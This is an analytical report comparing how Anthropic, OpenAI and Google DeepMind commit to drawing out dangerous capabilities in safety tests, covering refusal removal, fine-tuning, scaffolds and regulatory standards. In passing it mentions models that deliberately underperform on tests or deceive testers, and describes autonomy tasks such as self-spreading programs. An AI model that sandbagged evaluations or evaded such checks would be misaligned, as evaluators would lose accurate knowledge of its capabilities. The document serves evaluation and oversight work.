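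### How each revision changed the promises

The next table sorts the changes by whether they require more of the company, require less, or make its promise harder to check. A dash means no notable change.

| Revision | Tighter | Looser | Vaguer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic 2.0 (October 2024) | Must show that attackers would fail; tests without refusals for every danger | Six months between tests, up from three; scaffolds only to "consider" | 1% figure and sixfold buffer gone |
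| Anthropic 2.1 (March 2025) | A state programme added as an attacker | – | – |
| Anthropic 2.2 (May 2025) | – | – | Security covers fewer attackers; effect on tests unclear |
| Anthropic 3.0 (February 2026) | Must explain how it evaluates risks | No minimum method; no testing interval | "Significant effort" replaces the attacker |
| Anthropic 3.1 to 3.4 (April to July 2026) | More outside review; must disclose redactions | – | – |
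| OpenAI version 2 (April 2025) | Best available scaffolds; must publish scope of tests | No skill training for most models; no test at each doubling | "Will" becomes "intended to" |
| OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework (May 2026, alongside version 2) | Must give reasons for changes within 30 days | – | No technique or attacker named |
| Google DeepMind 2.0 (February 2025) | First sentence on preparing a model for tests | Covers likely enhancements, not all foreseeable ones | Sixfold and three-month figures gone |
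| Google DeepMind 3.0 (September 2025) | Assessment before first outside release | – | – |
| Google DeepMind 3.1 (April 2026) | Thinking time and specific threats added | May move an alarm it considers premature | Alarm may rest on more than test scores |

Each company removed some numbers from its framework in the first major revision. In February 2026, Anthropic removed the last number that governed tests, an interval of six months or a fourfold rise in effective compute. The remaining deadlines apply to reports.

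The frameworks have also shifted their emphasis from fine-tuning to scaffolding. All three companies mentioned fine-tuning for capability in their first frameworks, but only OpenAI still does. OpenAI has strengthened its commitment on scaffolding, and Google DeepMind has added one. This shift may simply reflect how people now use models, as agents with tools, but it means the companies now promise less about the risk from stolen models.

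### A model that cost $100 million

Suppose each company has spent $100 million on a model with ten times the effective compute of its last one. Each company will sell access to its model and keep the weights private.

Under Anthropic's first policy, an outsider could have checked very little. The rise in compute alone would have required one test during training, and the three-month rule might have added others. The 1% limit on further work would have been $1 million, but the testers did not have to spend it. A full round of the autonomy tests would have cost at most $50,000. For biology and hacking, the testers could choose among the better techniques they knew and decide when to stop.

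Under Anthropic's current policy, testers must put in "significant effort" but may skip fine-tuning, scaffolds and testing a version of the model without refusals. The company must cover the model in its next Risk Report, and probably in a separate analysis at release. Outsiders can check that these documents are published and contain evaluations. They can also see where Anthropic has removed material, because it has had to disclose each redaction since July. At least 200 employees receive the full Risk Report and can anonymously report violations of the policy, but they would struggle to say which rule poor elicitation had broken.

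OpenAI's testers had more to do under the beta. The tenfold rise in compute alone would have triggered three tests, and the testers would have needed at least four specially fine-tuned versions of the model, one for each category of risk. They could decide how much to spend on fine-tuning. Fine-tuning four versions would have added 0.04% to the training cost at $10,000 each, or 4% at $1 million each, and either amount would have met the commitment. If OpenAI had brought in outside auditors, they could have objected to the lower amount.

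Today OpenAI's testers must run automated tests before release, using the highest settings, a model that hardly ever refuses and the best scaffold available. They may skip training the model in dangerous skills, because the weights will stay private, and may skip testing during development unless forecasts justify it. OpenAI must publish the scope of its tests. If it names the scaffold, outsiders can judge whether a better one was available, and can try their own scaffolds on tasks the released model does not refuse.

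Under Google DeepMind's first framework, the company would have aimed to test the model once, based on its compute, with no instructions for preparing it. Testers must now assess the model before its first general release and should "seek" to give it suitable scaffolding and thinking time. They are allowed to skip fine-tuning, and probably also tests of a version without refusals. Outsiders can see when the model is released, but the framework alone gives them no right to learn how the company tested it.

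Of these six texts, only OpenAI's beta required testers to train a version of the model being tested in each dangerous skill. Only Anthropic's first policy included a figure for effort, and the company could have met it without spending most of the money.

### What comparisons across the industry measure

METR checked twelve frameworks for nine elements in the December 2025 edition of its *Common Elements* and quoted the relevant passages. Elicitation was the least common element, appearing in seven frameworks. All twelve addressed accountability, and eleven addressed protecting model weights from theft.

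Some of the firmest wording came from companies outside the three compared here. G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi, wrote that its evaluations "will incorporate" techniques such as prompt engineering, fine-tuning and tools, partly to overcome refusals. Microsoft promised concerted efforts, including fine-tuning a model for the capability being tested or improving its performance through prompting and scaffolding. It would also extrapolate to the resources of likely attackers. Meta would consider the tools an attacker might use when preparing the version it tested, and might also consider the attacker's budget. Amazon promised "maximal capability evaluations" to find the outer bounds of what its models can do, but named no technique. Its aim is bolder than that of OpenAI, which treats any single round of elicitation as a lower bound.

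Naver, a South Korean internet company, planned to test its models every three months, or sooner if their performance rose sixfold, but METR found no elicitation commitment in Naver's framework. Without one, Naver could test on schedule and still learn little about what its models can do.

METR's method suits a first survey but not a ranking, because it marks each element only as present or absent. Google DeepMind's "seek" therefore counts as much as G42's "will". The count is also a year old and uses version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy. Version 3.4 would probably fail by the same standard, which would leave six of the twelve passing if the others have not changed.

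The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) examines companies' reported practice rather than their commitments. It covers one model from each of eight companies, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and compares the reported testing with the elicitation standard in a European code of practice. It includes details that METR's count misses, such as flexible limits on how long a model can work in hacking tests, and weapons tests that count a success if any of five attempts succeeds. Practice bears more directly on safety than commitments do, but the institute can assess only what a company reports, so a thorough developer that publishes little may look no better than a careless one. The comparison is also limited to models from 2025.

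Comparing the frameworks on separate questions is more useful than giving each an overall grade, because the grade would depend heavily on what the grader values. Counting the techniques promised in the current frameworks would put OpenAI first and Anthropic last, while ranking the companies by how much the public is entitled to learn about the tests would put Anthropic first and Google DeepMind last. Neither ranking would reflect the size of a company's safety buffer, which might make up for some weak elicitation.

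### The case for fixed rules

A company usually has to decide how hard to test a model when a delay would be most damaging. The model is nearly finished, competitors are releasing theirs, and a high score on a dangerous task means more safeguards. Further elicitation usually raises the score, so testers can get a conveniently low score by stopping early, without lying. If the company set the amount of effort a year earlier, the people under pressure have less to decide.

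Anthropic has described this effect in its own work. It considers the "forcing function" its policy provided a past success, and wants its new Frontier Safety Roadmap, a published set of safety goals, to have the same effect. It says that without a forcing function, work that can conflict with "immediate competitive and commercial priorities" would be hard to prioritise. Elicitation is work of this kind, since it takes staff and computing power and mainly produces unwelcome findings. But the roadmap's goals are not hard commitments, and the policy no longer has a binding rule on elicitation.

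Fixed rules are also easier to check. A reader can check a promise of ten attempts at each task against one line in a system card. To challenge a promise of "appropriate scaffolding", a critic has to find out which scaffolds were available and then argue that the company should have used a better one. A fixed procedure also makes scores comparable over time. When testers change the scaffold with every model, a rise in score from 25 to 43 could come from the model or from the scaffold.

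A framework can become better reasoned while binding the company less. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an early critique of version 2, praises its structure and clearer thinking about how tests and safeguards fit together. But it concludes that the framework "isn't much of a commitment", because the sections on safeguards generally do not state how much assurance OpenAI needs.

Even a firm rule has to be interpreted. Under version 2, OpenAI must halt further development of a model with Critical hacking ability until it has specified adequate safeguards. On August 7, 2026, OpenAI determined that Astra might have reached this level. OpenAI says it paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) on its latest models for two weeks that summer, and its largest planned run was still on hold on August 18. But some Astra training went ahead under stricter security requirements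 that OpenAI had written itself. The rule probably made these steps easier to take, though the Hugging Face break-in may have mattered more.

### The case for judgement

Fixed numbers go out of date. If better methods let a company train an equally capable model for $10 million instead of $100 million, 1% of the training cost falls from $1 million to $100,000, even though attackers have as much money as before.

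Definitions can also become outdated quickly. Anthropic's threshold for automated research depends partly on whether AI progress has doubled in speed. The company revised the definition in April 2026 and again in July, both within five months of rewriting the policy, and conceded that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize". A company that cannot keep a definition stable for half a year has some reason not to commit to one testing method for several years.

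A company can also follow a numerical rule and still test poorly. In the invented hacking case, the model refuses 80 of the 100 tasks. If it refuses them every time, ten attempts at each task cannot bring its score above 20, and the alarm is at 50. The testers would have followed a rule of ten attempts and learned almost nothing. Small differences in a rule can also decide the result. Without refusals and with tools, the same model solves about 48 tasks on average with three attempts at each and just over 50 with four, so a rule of three attempts would miss the danger that a rule of four would catch. Nobody writing the rule in advance could have known which to choose.

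Real frameworks contain numbers with this weakness. According to METR, xAI would release a system only if it answered fewer than one in twenty of a set of restricted questions about biology and chemistry. Outsiders with the questions could easily check this, but it measures whether the model refuses to answer rather than what it knows. Magic, a startup that builds coding models, planned to introduce its full set of tests for dangerous capabilities once a model scored above 50% on a public coding benchmark, but a model could become good at biology long before reaching that score.

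These examples count against particular numbers more than against rules in general. A rule can require testing a version of the model that does not refuse without setting any number. The case for judgement is strongest on how much effort to make and which tools to use, and weak on whether to remove refusals, try more than once, or find out why a model failed. A sensible framework would make these last three steps minimum requirements and leave the rest to the testers. Testers might treat the minimum as the whole job, but a company with no minimum can do even less.

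Whoever makes the judgement must also have no stake in a low score. Anthropic, which now relies on judgement more than the other two companies, accepts this in principle. It thinks third parties should ideally decide which developers must argue for the safety of their systems and whether those arguments are adequate. For now, Anthropic's chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decision on whether its own risk assessment is adequate.

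### A general standard with disclosure of method

A middle course is to set a general standard of effort and make companies disclose how they met it. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI comes close to this. Companies that sign it must use at least state-of-the-art elicitation techniques to minimise under-elicitation and reduce the risk that a model deceives its testers. Its examples include scaffolds, tools, fine-tuning and more computing power during the test. The Future of Life Institute, summarising the standard, adds that elicitation must match the capabilities of potential misusers and the model's expected use.

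Regulators apply the European code's standard whatever a company writes in its own framework, so signatories gain little by being vague. California's law instead holds large developers to their own frameworks, so a cautious lawyer would advise against precise promises, which make violations easier to prove. OpenAI uses its Frontier Governance Framework for both the code and the law, but under the code it is only the public summary of a fuller document. OpenAI may therefore have told European regulators more about its methods than it has told the public.

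The code also has gaps. Under *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), a copy of its safety chapter, a company may use less advanced methods if those methods can "conclusively" rule out a systemic risk. A model's failure on a test can seldom do that, so regulators would have to read the exception narrowly. The elicitation standard does not apply to the lighter tests that companies run between full assessments. The results of these tests help decide whether a deeper assessment follows, so poor elicitation could leave a problem undiscovered.

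A more basic difficulty is that "state of the art" depends partly on what the leading developers do. If they all stopped fine-tuning models for dangerous skills, each could point to the others and call its own tests state of the art. Regulators could counter this by comparing those tests with academic work and outside testers' results, but they would need to know what each company had done.

*Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), on the website EU Artificial Intelligence Act, explains that the rules for general-purpose models took effect in August 2025, but that the European Commission could enforce them only from August 2, 2026. The Commission can now request information, demand access to a model or order a recall. A company may decline to follow the code and show by other means that it complies with the law. It is still unclear how strictly regulators will interpret the elicitation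 standard.

For disclosure to work, companies have to name their techniques and also report how often the tested version refused, how many attempts it had, which scaffold it used and how much fine-tuning it received. Showing how the score changed as the effort increased would help even more. In the hacking case, the model solves 43 tasks on average with one attempt at each, about 46 with two and about 52 with five. A reader who saw only the first two figures could tell that 43 was not the model's limit, without any rule about the right number of attempts.

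Companies have a fair objection to publishing everything, since a scaffold that makes a model much better at hacking would also be useful to criminals. They could give the full method to regulators or outside assessors and publish a summary. OpenAI has begun to set terms for outside assessors. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company published four areas for them to examine and seven principles to follow, one of which gives the company time to fix problems before the findings come out. That delay is reasonable for a security flaw but makes less sense when the finding is that the company's tests were too weak, because the public would keep relying on a misleading score.

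Anthropic could extend two ideas in its current policy to elicitation. First, when it describes a safeguard in a Risk Report, it must keep to that description or track and report noteworthy changes. The same rule for test methods would let testers replace an outdated scaffold without letting the company lower its effort unnoticed. Second, Anthropic wants its own staff to become better at finding jailbreaks than all the participants combined in its bug bounty programmes, which pay outsiders to find flaws. For elicitation, outside experts with the same access would try to beat the company's scores, and the company would have to test again if they beat them by a wide margin. This standard would rise as techniques improved, and a company could meet it with poor work only if the outsiders also did poor work.

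## Fine-tuned and helpful-only models in the companies' test reports

In October 2024, Anthropic admitted that some of its tests for dangerous capabilities had lacked basic elicitation techniques. In September 2026, seven months after deleting its written minimum for elicitation, Anthropic was still testing for chemical and biological risks with a version of Claude that had no refusal training. This was the most important practice the old policy had required. Anthropic does not mention extra training in biology or chemistry for these tests, but no version of its policy had firmly required such training.

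### The 2024 compliance review

When Anthropic published version 2.0 of its policy, it reviewed how well it had followed version 1.0 over the previous year. It found four cases where it had not met "the full letter" of its requirements, and judged that each posed minimal risk.

Anthropic had finished its most recent evaluations three days after the three-month deadline. It said that its teams had used the time to refine their elicitation and that this had improved the evaluations. A three-day delay is trivial, and finishing tests properly matters more than meeting a date. But the delay does little to justify doubling the interval to six months, as Anthropic then did, because a few days' grace would have solved the problem. The old rule also seemed to require testing to be finished by the deadline, which is awkward when nobody knows beforehand how long thorough testing will take.

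Anthropic had also replaced the sample tasks in its autonomy tests because it believed the new ones better tested work that takes an expert two to eight hours. Version 1.0 of the policy called the original tasks placeholders, but it could be read as requiring an amendment before Anthropic used others. Not amending the policy first was mostly a procedural lapse, but the new tasks make scores harder to compare, because passing half of one set may take more ability than passing half of another.

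Anthropic also admitted, more seriously, that some evaluations had lacked "basic elicitation techniques such as best-of-N or chain-of-thought prompting". In chain-of-thought prompting, the tester asks the model to write out its reasoning before it answers, which takes an extra line in the prompt and a little more computing. Version 1.0 had called for techniques close to the best that Anthropic knew, and neither of these was new or expensive. Anthropic already allowed ten attempts at each task in its autonomy tests, so it knew that repeated attempts could improve results.

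Anthropic wrote that its internal Capability Report disclosed these gaps and that it believed the risk of substantial under-elicitation was low. The company did not say in the public review which evaluations had the gaps or how much higher the scores might have been.

In one domain, which it did not name, Anthropic relied on observation and rough predictions rather than on evaluations explicitly designed to establish the sixfold safety buffer. It considered this acceptable because capabilities were improving fairly smoothly with scale, but warned that it might need quantitative predictions in future.

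Anthropic responded to three of the four shortfalls by changing the policy. It changed its practice only in response to the fourth, the missing techniques, by starting to track such gaps systematically. More generally, it concluded that the policy needed more flexibility and that the company needed to track its compliance better. It could also have concluded that the policy needed a short list of required techniques, which would probably have helped testers notice that they had left out chain-of-thought prompting.

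### How much the missing techniques mattered

An Anthropic employee who had worked on the policy later clarified the company's statement in a public online discussion. The employee wrote that there had been significant under-elicitation, but that the models were so far from the thresholds that they were unlikely to cross them even with better elicitation.

According to the employee, the scores were substantially too low, and the conclusion held only because the models were far from dangerous. Anyone who read only the official review would think the scores were roughly right. Anthropic's page still had the original wording as of its May 2026 update.

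Weak testing matters less when a model scores far below the danger level. If a model scores S and the danger level is T, the conclusion that the model is safe holds as long as the tests understate its ability by a factor of less than T/S. For a danger level of 50, that limit is 10 if the model scores 5 and about 1.7 if it scores 30.

In the invented hacking case, allowing ten attempts per task instead of one multiplied the score by about 1.4, while removing refusals multiplied it by five. If Anthropic's testers had already dealt with refusals and had left out only repeated attempts or written reasoning, a large distance would probably have been enough, and the employee's explanation is convincing. The explanation is much less convincing if the models were also refusing some of the tasks.

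Another weakness of the explanation is that Anthropic had to measure the distance with the same tests. In one domain it had no test designed to show how much room was left, and it did not say whether the missing techniques affected that domain too.

Each generation of models also comes closer to the thresholds. In February 2026, Anthropic wrote that it was becoming harder to rule out with confidence that a model had crossed its threshold for automated AI research. By then, a gap in elicitation that made no difference in 2024 could have changed the result.

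### Which version of Claude produced which result

By 2026, Anthropic's system cards described several versions of each model, and a score is hard to interpret without knowing which version produced it. In June, Anthropic released one new model in two forms. Claude Fable 5, for general use, had safeguards that blocked tasks in high-risk fields such as biology and cybersecurity. Claude Mythos 5 had the relevant safeguards lifted and was available only to a small number of trusted partners.

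Mythos is not a helpful-only model. In its September 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic describes Mythos 5.1 as having "no safeguards" but reports that refusals tended to lower scores in several kinds of test. For those tests, it took some results from a helpful-only snapshot, a copy saved earlier in training.

| Chemical and biological tests | Version used |
|---|---|
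| Attempts by experts and non-experts to get dangerous help (red teaming) | Generally the earlier helpful-only snapshot, with extended thinking, web search and research tools |
| Planning exercise for teams of biologists | Generally the same snapshot and tools |
| Automated tests on known biological weapons | The earlier helpful-only snapshot for several of the scores |
| Automated tests on new biological weapons | The final version of Mythos 5.1 |

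Anthropic is not quite consistent about this. In a summary two pages earlier, it states that it ran all the evaluations in that section on the final snapshot of the model. The detailed account is more likely to be right.

None of the versions in the table combines the final training with the removal of refusals, so their scores can also understate what the final model could do without refusals. Suppose an earlier helpful-only snapshot tries 100 tasks and solves 20, while the final version refuses 80 of them and solves 6 of the other 20. The final version succeeds at 30% of the tasks it tries, so without refusals it might solve about 30 of the 100, more than either version solved, if the tasks it accepts are typical.

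Testers can check for this by comparing the two versions on tasks that neither refuses. Anthropic calls its earlier snapshot "representative" but does not explain there how it established this. It says it evaluates several snapshots during training and considers the trend as well as the release candidate's capabilities. That should catch a large late improvement, at least on tasks that the final version does not refuse.

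Even the helpful-only snapshot sometimes refused or underperformed on what Anthropic calls "a small fraction" of biology tasks that were harmful or dual-use (having both peaceful and harmful uses). Anthropic had seen the same behaviour in Mythos 5 and believes it does not significantly affect the conclusions. This is plausible for refusals, since a model that refused 2% of tasks would lose at most two percentage points from its score. Underperformance is harder to allow for, because a deliberately poor answer can look like a genuine mistake. Anthropic gives no figure for either in its description of the tests.

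Anthropic had also updated a test of virology knowledge so that newer models could use their thinking and effort settings. These settings serve much the same purpose as chain-of-thought prompting, one of the techniques missing from some tests in 2024. Anthropic judged the updated test equivalent to the old one.

### What experts could draw out

Much of the elicitation in these tests depended on the people using the model. Anthropic asked specialists in chemical and biological defence, virology and biosecurity to develop catastrophic scenarios with the model's help. They then rated that help on a scale from 0 (nothing beyond textbooks and a simple web search) to 4 (rare insights comparable to a world-leading expert's). The biologists' median rating was 2. Two of the chemists thought the model comparable to a knowledgeable expert, which corresponds to a 3, but another gave it 0.

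When chemists disagree this much about one model, the result probably depends on who asks the questions, which scenario they choose and how strictly they mark. If the aim is to find the most a model can do, the highest rating is more informative than the median. Anthropic gives weight to the highest rating, noting that no expert in its tests has yet rated a model as equal to a world-leading expert. With so few chemists, though, one more skilled tester could give a model that rating.

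For the first time, Anthropic also had its own STEM Fellows try to design a new or enhanced agent capable of mass harm. The model contributed substantially to the designs, but the plans were rated only marginally feasible. The fellows found they needed their own subject knowledge to ask questions that produced useful answers. An attacker with less knowledge would therefore probably get less help from the same model, though a more knowledgeable one might get more.

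A separate exercise, run with Frontier Design Group, paired five biologists with experts in using language models and gave them 16 hours to plan a defence against an imaginary engineered crop disease. Two teams included specialists in plant disease, and three had general microbiologists. The specialist teams scored slightly higher, but the graders could not reliably tell the two groups' work apart, and the best generalist team beat one of the specialist teams on every measure. Seven of the nine participants thought they could not have completed the task without the model.

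The exercise handled elicitation well because each biologist worked with someone who knew how to get the most from a model, and a model is unlikely to refuse to help protect a crop. But 16 hours is far less time than the well-resourced team described in Anthropic's threshold for new weapons could spend on the problem.

Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5.1 could not replace a world-leading specialist in developing new weapons. The company cited weak original ideas, poor strategic judgement, confidence that did not match accuracy, and mistakes that take considerable expertise to catch. However, the red teamers had mostly used the helpful-only snapshot, and Anthropic acknowledged that some of these weaknesses "may be more pronounced" in that version. It also saw some of them in Mythos 5.1 and said it was working on remedies.

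Testers can therefore still underestimate what the final model could do without refusals if the helpful-only model reasons slightly worse. Anthropic based its verdict on new weapons partly on weaknesses that the choice of version could have exaggerated. The verdict may well be right, because it also rests on automated tests of the final model, but the expert evidence for it is weaker than it first appears.

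### Whether Anthropic trained the model in the dangerous subject

Fine-tuning the model on biology or chemistry could show whether these weaknesses are easy to fix. Some of them might be. Red teamers found that the model's first answers dismissed practical obstacles, but that it readily revised its plans when challenged. The relevant knowledge may already have been in the model, which would then only need training to raise objections sooner. Other failures look harder to fix, such as tenfold errors in scaling up a process or returning to the same design whatever the prompt.

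When describing how it tested Mythos 5.1 for these risks, Anthropic says it removed harmlessness training and used thinking time and tools, but it does not mention training the model in either subject. The omission does not rule out such training.

There are reasonable arguments against training a model to be good at weapons work. Doing so creates a dangerous model that the company then has to guard. The training may also add little for known weapons, because Anthropic already applies the stronger protections there and says it may therefore spend less time discussing whether a model has crossed the threshold.

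These arguments are weaker for new weapons. Anthropic judged Mythos 5.1 to be below that threshold, and the attacker it has in mind could afford to retrain a stolen model. Anthropic still restricted access to dual-use research biology, as it had for Mythos 5. This reduces the harm if its judgment is wrong, but restrictions on customers don't stop someone who has the weights.

*Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (ai.rud.is, 2026), a commentary on the company's latest Risk Report, describes an experiment in which Anthropic tested its defences against distillation by training base models on transcripts from real use. The results for biology were mixed. This kind of experiment measures what an imitator could learn from Claude's answers rather than what Claude itself could do after further training, but it suggests that Anthropic has much of what it would need to measure the latter.

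The next table separates what Anthropic reported doing, what it admitted leaving out, and what it did not state when describing its methods.

| | The 2024 review | The September 2026 system card |
|---|---|---|
| Done and reported | New autonomy tasks; extra days spent on elicitation | Helpful-only snapshot for most expert tests and several automated scores; thinking time and tools |
| Not done, by Anthropic's account | Best-of-N or chain-of-thought in some tests; design for a sixfold buffer in one domain | Automated tests on new weapons used the final version, not the helpful-only one |
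| Not stated | Which tests lacked the techniques; the effect on scores | How often the helpful-only snapshot refused; whether any version had training in biology or chemistry |

### Hacking tests without the filters

In cybersecurity, some safeguards are separate from the model. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* says the company's generally released models come with classifiers, programs that check inputs and outputs in real time and block prohibited activity such as developing malware. Outside organisations that test models' hacking ability before a release can receive versions with these safeguards reduced.

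Switching off a classifier is simpler than training a helpful-only model, and it does not change the model's abilities, whereas training a model not to refuse can also make it reason worse. With the classifier off, however, the model may still refuse requests itself. If a report says only that the company reduced its cyber safeguards, readers cannot tell whether refusals affected the score.

More customers can now use a model in this state. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Fable and Mythos are still the same underlying model, and organisations doing beneficial work in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos. Tests of Mythos therefore show what approved customers already have, as well as what a thief or a successful jailbreaker might get. Approved customers are also likely to be skilled at using the model.

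Anthropic assesses four threats under its Responsible Scaling Policy: known weapons, new weapons, misaligned models in high-stakes settings, and automated research. Hacking is not among them. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) goes through the November system card in order, and the card puts the cyber results in their own chapter after the policy's evaluations. The elicitation clause in version 2.0 applied to the policy's capability thresholds, so restoring it would not automatically cover the hacking tests. The quality of those tests depends on Anthropic's own practice and on whatever the law requires.

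### The Risk Reports after the promise disappeared

Anthropic's first Risk Report after the rewrite, in February 2026, also included a section on Claude Opus 4.6 with reduced refusals. This is weak evidence about the new policy's effect, because the company had already assessed Opus 4.6 before version 3.0 took effect. The tests of Mythos 5.1 are better evidence, because they came months after the policy stopped requiring a version without refusals.

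The chapters on chemical and biological weapons in the August 2026 Risk Report describe a different problem. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) reports that Anthropic's classifiers against biological weapons did not cover contractors' traffic from May 2025, when the company first deployed models with these safeguards, until April 2026. The article treats this as the report's most serious disclosure, although most press coverage led with misalignment. According to ai.rud.is, Anthropic had not noticed the gap earlier and retroactively raised its risk rating for known weapons, though to no higher than "low".

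The gap concerns safeguards, but it weakens the argument that a misleadingly low test score does no harm once strong protections are in place. For eleven months, Anthropic believed that such protections covered traffic that lacked them. When a safeguard fails, the company has to work out what people could have obtained in the meantime, which requires knowing what the model can do without the safeguard.

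An outside reviewer might have asked how well Anthropic could answer that question. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the Long-Term Benefit Trust could have requested an external review of the August report but had not. He recommends that it request one at least for the next report.

Anthropic has so far continued to test helpful-only models after its written promise to do so ended, but it can now scale back its tests without breaking a specific rule. It already says it may omit "high-effort forms of investigation", such as trials of how much a model helps people, for models that do not push the frontier. This saves work on minor releases, but Anthropic then relies on lighter tests to decide whether to skip a trial, as OpenAI does with its Deep Dives.

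### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

The OpenAI models in the Hugging Face incident had reduced safeguards. This broadly matches what version 2 of the company's framework requires, although such models could still refuse more often than the "negligible" rate it allows.

These tests and the fine-tuning of gpt-oss do not establish whether OpenAI kept the beta's broader promise to fine-tune models for each kind of misuse. The models used in the hacking tests had fewer safeguards but may not have had extra training in hacking, and the fine-tuning of gpt-oss is no evidence of how OpenAI treated models that it kept private.

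Google DeepMind publishes its full evaluation results in safety reports and summarises them in model cards. Testers may have used a helpful-only version or fine-tuning even if the model card mentions neither. The safety report is the place to check, and the one for Gemini 4 Argon has sections on elicitation.

Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* found that Anthropic gave more information than OpenAI and Google did about how its models compare with others and about contamination (test material that may also have been in the training data). This does not show that Anthropic was better at drawing out its models' abilities. The analysis also found that outsiders could not reproduce several of the strongest benchmark results, because these depended on internal testing software, proprietary methods, large computing budgets or settings unavailable to the public.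 It noted that such practices were common across the industry.

Outsiders face a greater obstacle with helpful-only models, because they normally need the company's permission to use one. Anthropic says it gives external evaluators versions with harmlessness training, without it, or both. An evaluator with both versions could publish how often each refuses and how each scores on the tasks that neither refuses. Readers could use these figures to see how much refusals, or a weaker helpful-only version, had lowered the scores, and the figures would be of little use to an attacker.

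## Scaffolds in tests of autonomy, AI research and hacking

A model that never refuses can still fail a long task because of the software around it. In September 2026, OpenAI placed its model Astra at the Critical level for hacking "with the right tools and access", relying on tests in which the model's tools mattered. In November, Anthropic determined that it had met its threshold for automated AI research, based on its rate of progress and what it expected from future models, although it did not think its newest model had met the threshold.

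### How a scaffold carries a model through a long task

A language model on its own only produces text. To break into a server or run an experiment, it needs a program that passes its commands to a computer, returns the output and prompts the model for the next command. This loop is the core of a scaffold. Most of a scaffold's other parts deal with the ways long tasks go wrong.

Errors accumulate over long tasks. A model that gets each step right 95% of the time will complete a 40-step task only 13% of the time if a single uncorrected error ruins the result. A scaffold that makes the same model check each step and retry a failed one once raises the rate to 90% if the checks catch every error, and to 35% if they catch half. Reliable checks are easier to build for hacking, where a command usually either works or doesn't, than for research, where a flawed experiment can still produce a plausible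 graph.

Memory is another problem, because a model can take in a limited amount of text at once and usually rereads the record of its work before each step. If each step adds 5,000 tokens (pieces of words) to the record, the model reads about 4.1 million tokens over 40 steps. A scaffold that replaces the record with a 5,000-token summary after every ten steps cuts this to about 1.25 million, but a summary may leave out a detail from step 3 that the model needs at step 35.

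Using fewer tokens matters when testers limit them. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government testing body, capped its hacking tests at 2.5 million tokens per task. According to ARY News' *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*, the cap helps testers compare models but understates what they can do. If a cap of that size covered everything the model read, the first scaffold in the example would run out of tokens after step 31, and the second would finish with half of them unused.

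A scaffold can also restart the whole task. On CyScenarioBench, a set of complete hacking scenarios from the security company Irregular, Anthropic's Mythos 5 finished 36.7% of runs and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished 26%, with one attempt each, according to the research summaries on jc-aiwiki. If Mythos 5 had the same chance in every scenario, ten independent attempts would solve 99% of them at least once. If it always solves the same scenarios and always fails the others, ten attempts would leave the score at 36.7%. The actual ten-attempt score is presumably somewhere in between, but it can't be calculated from the single-attempt score alone.

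Finally, a scaffold can run several copies of a model, with one planning, others trying different routes and another checking the results. This saves time and can catch mistakes, but it multiplies the cost, and copies of one model may share its weaknesses. When Anthropic sketched its higher safety levels in 2023, it thought it would be hard to predict what "many cooperating AIs with significant resources" could do, and testing one agent at a time does not show this.

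### Why "best available" is hard to check

Of the three companies, only OpenAI promises to use the best scaffolds available, but which scaffold is best depends on how much is spent per task. Suppose one scaffold solves 40% of a set of tasks at $1 per task and 45% at $100, while another solves 20% at $1 and 70% at $100. Testers with little money would choose the first in good faith, while a well-funded criminal group would choose the second.

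It is also unclear what counts as available. The best scaffold for a model may be private software that belongs to the model's developer or a security firm. Developers train models to work with particular tools, so a scaffold that helps one model may lower another's score. Even a well-chosen scaffold can be out of date by the time the model is released.

A company could make the promise easier to check by disclosing its own scaffold and costs and by running at least one outside scaffold for comparison. If the outside scaffold did better at the same cost, that would show the company had not used the best one. A worse result would give readers some reason to believe the company, but it would not prove that the company had kept its promise.

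### From copying itself to doing research

Anthropic's five sample tasks in 2023 were meant as early steps towards a model that could survive on its own. Two are described earlier. The other three were to imitate Anthropic's service to collect customers' access keys, exploit a flaw in a test server, and write a program that would spread across a few barely protected test machines. The model had a command line with internet access. Testers had to give it the instructions exactly as written and could not answer questions, although many tasks deliberately left out details.

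The spreading program had to run a working AI agent on each machine it reached. The model could not see its own scaffold, so it had to write a new one. This part of the test is still relevant, because a model that can build a good scaffold can make up for some of its testers' poor choices if they give it the time and permission to build one.

Anthropic replaced these tasks, which tested whether a model could function without human help, within a year. In version 2.0 of its policy, it made the ability to do a wide range of two- to eight-hour software tasks a checkpoint, a level that called for closer assessment. In March 2025 it split its threshold for AI research in two. The lower level was the ability to fully automate entry-level research work at Anthropic, and the higher one was dramatic acceleration of progress.

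OpenAI's tests for self-improvement also involved research work. In 2025 they included MLE-bench, a set of 75 past machine learning competitions, and PaperBench, in which an agent tries to reproduce published research. Another test used 20 problems that had each delayed a major OpenAI project by at least a day. The model received the code and records from the failed work and had one attempt to explain what went wrong. Google DeepMind has used RE-Bench, a set of seven research engineering tasks designed by METR, in which human experts and AI agents can work under the same time limits.

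Scaffolds help more in some of these tests than in others. In a competition, an agent can measure its own progress, so more time and more attempts usually raise its score. An agent that has to explain a failure has no such measure, so producing more explanations helps only if it can tell which one is right.

### When the models outgrew the tasks

By April 2026, Anthropic's scored research tasks had become too easy. According to *Section 2*, an outside summary of the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, the model did better than top human performers on every task in the set. On one task, making a small program run faster, its best result was a 399-fold speedup. Claude Opus 4.5 had reached 252-fold, and Opus 4.6 only 190-fold. Since Opus 4.6 was the newer of those two models, its lower score is probably partly due to luck or the test set-up, especially as the measure counts only the best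 result.

A promise of better scaffolding is of little use when a model already scores above a test's alarm threshold, because testers would learn little more from a higher score. They need harder tasks, which take longer to write. Experts also take longer to attempt them, so measuring human performance is costly.

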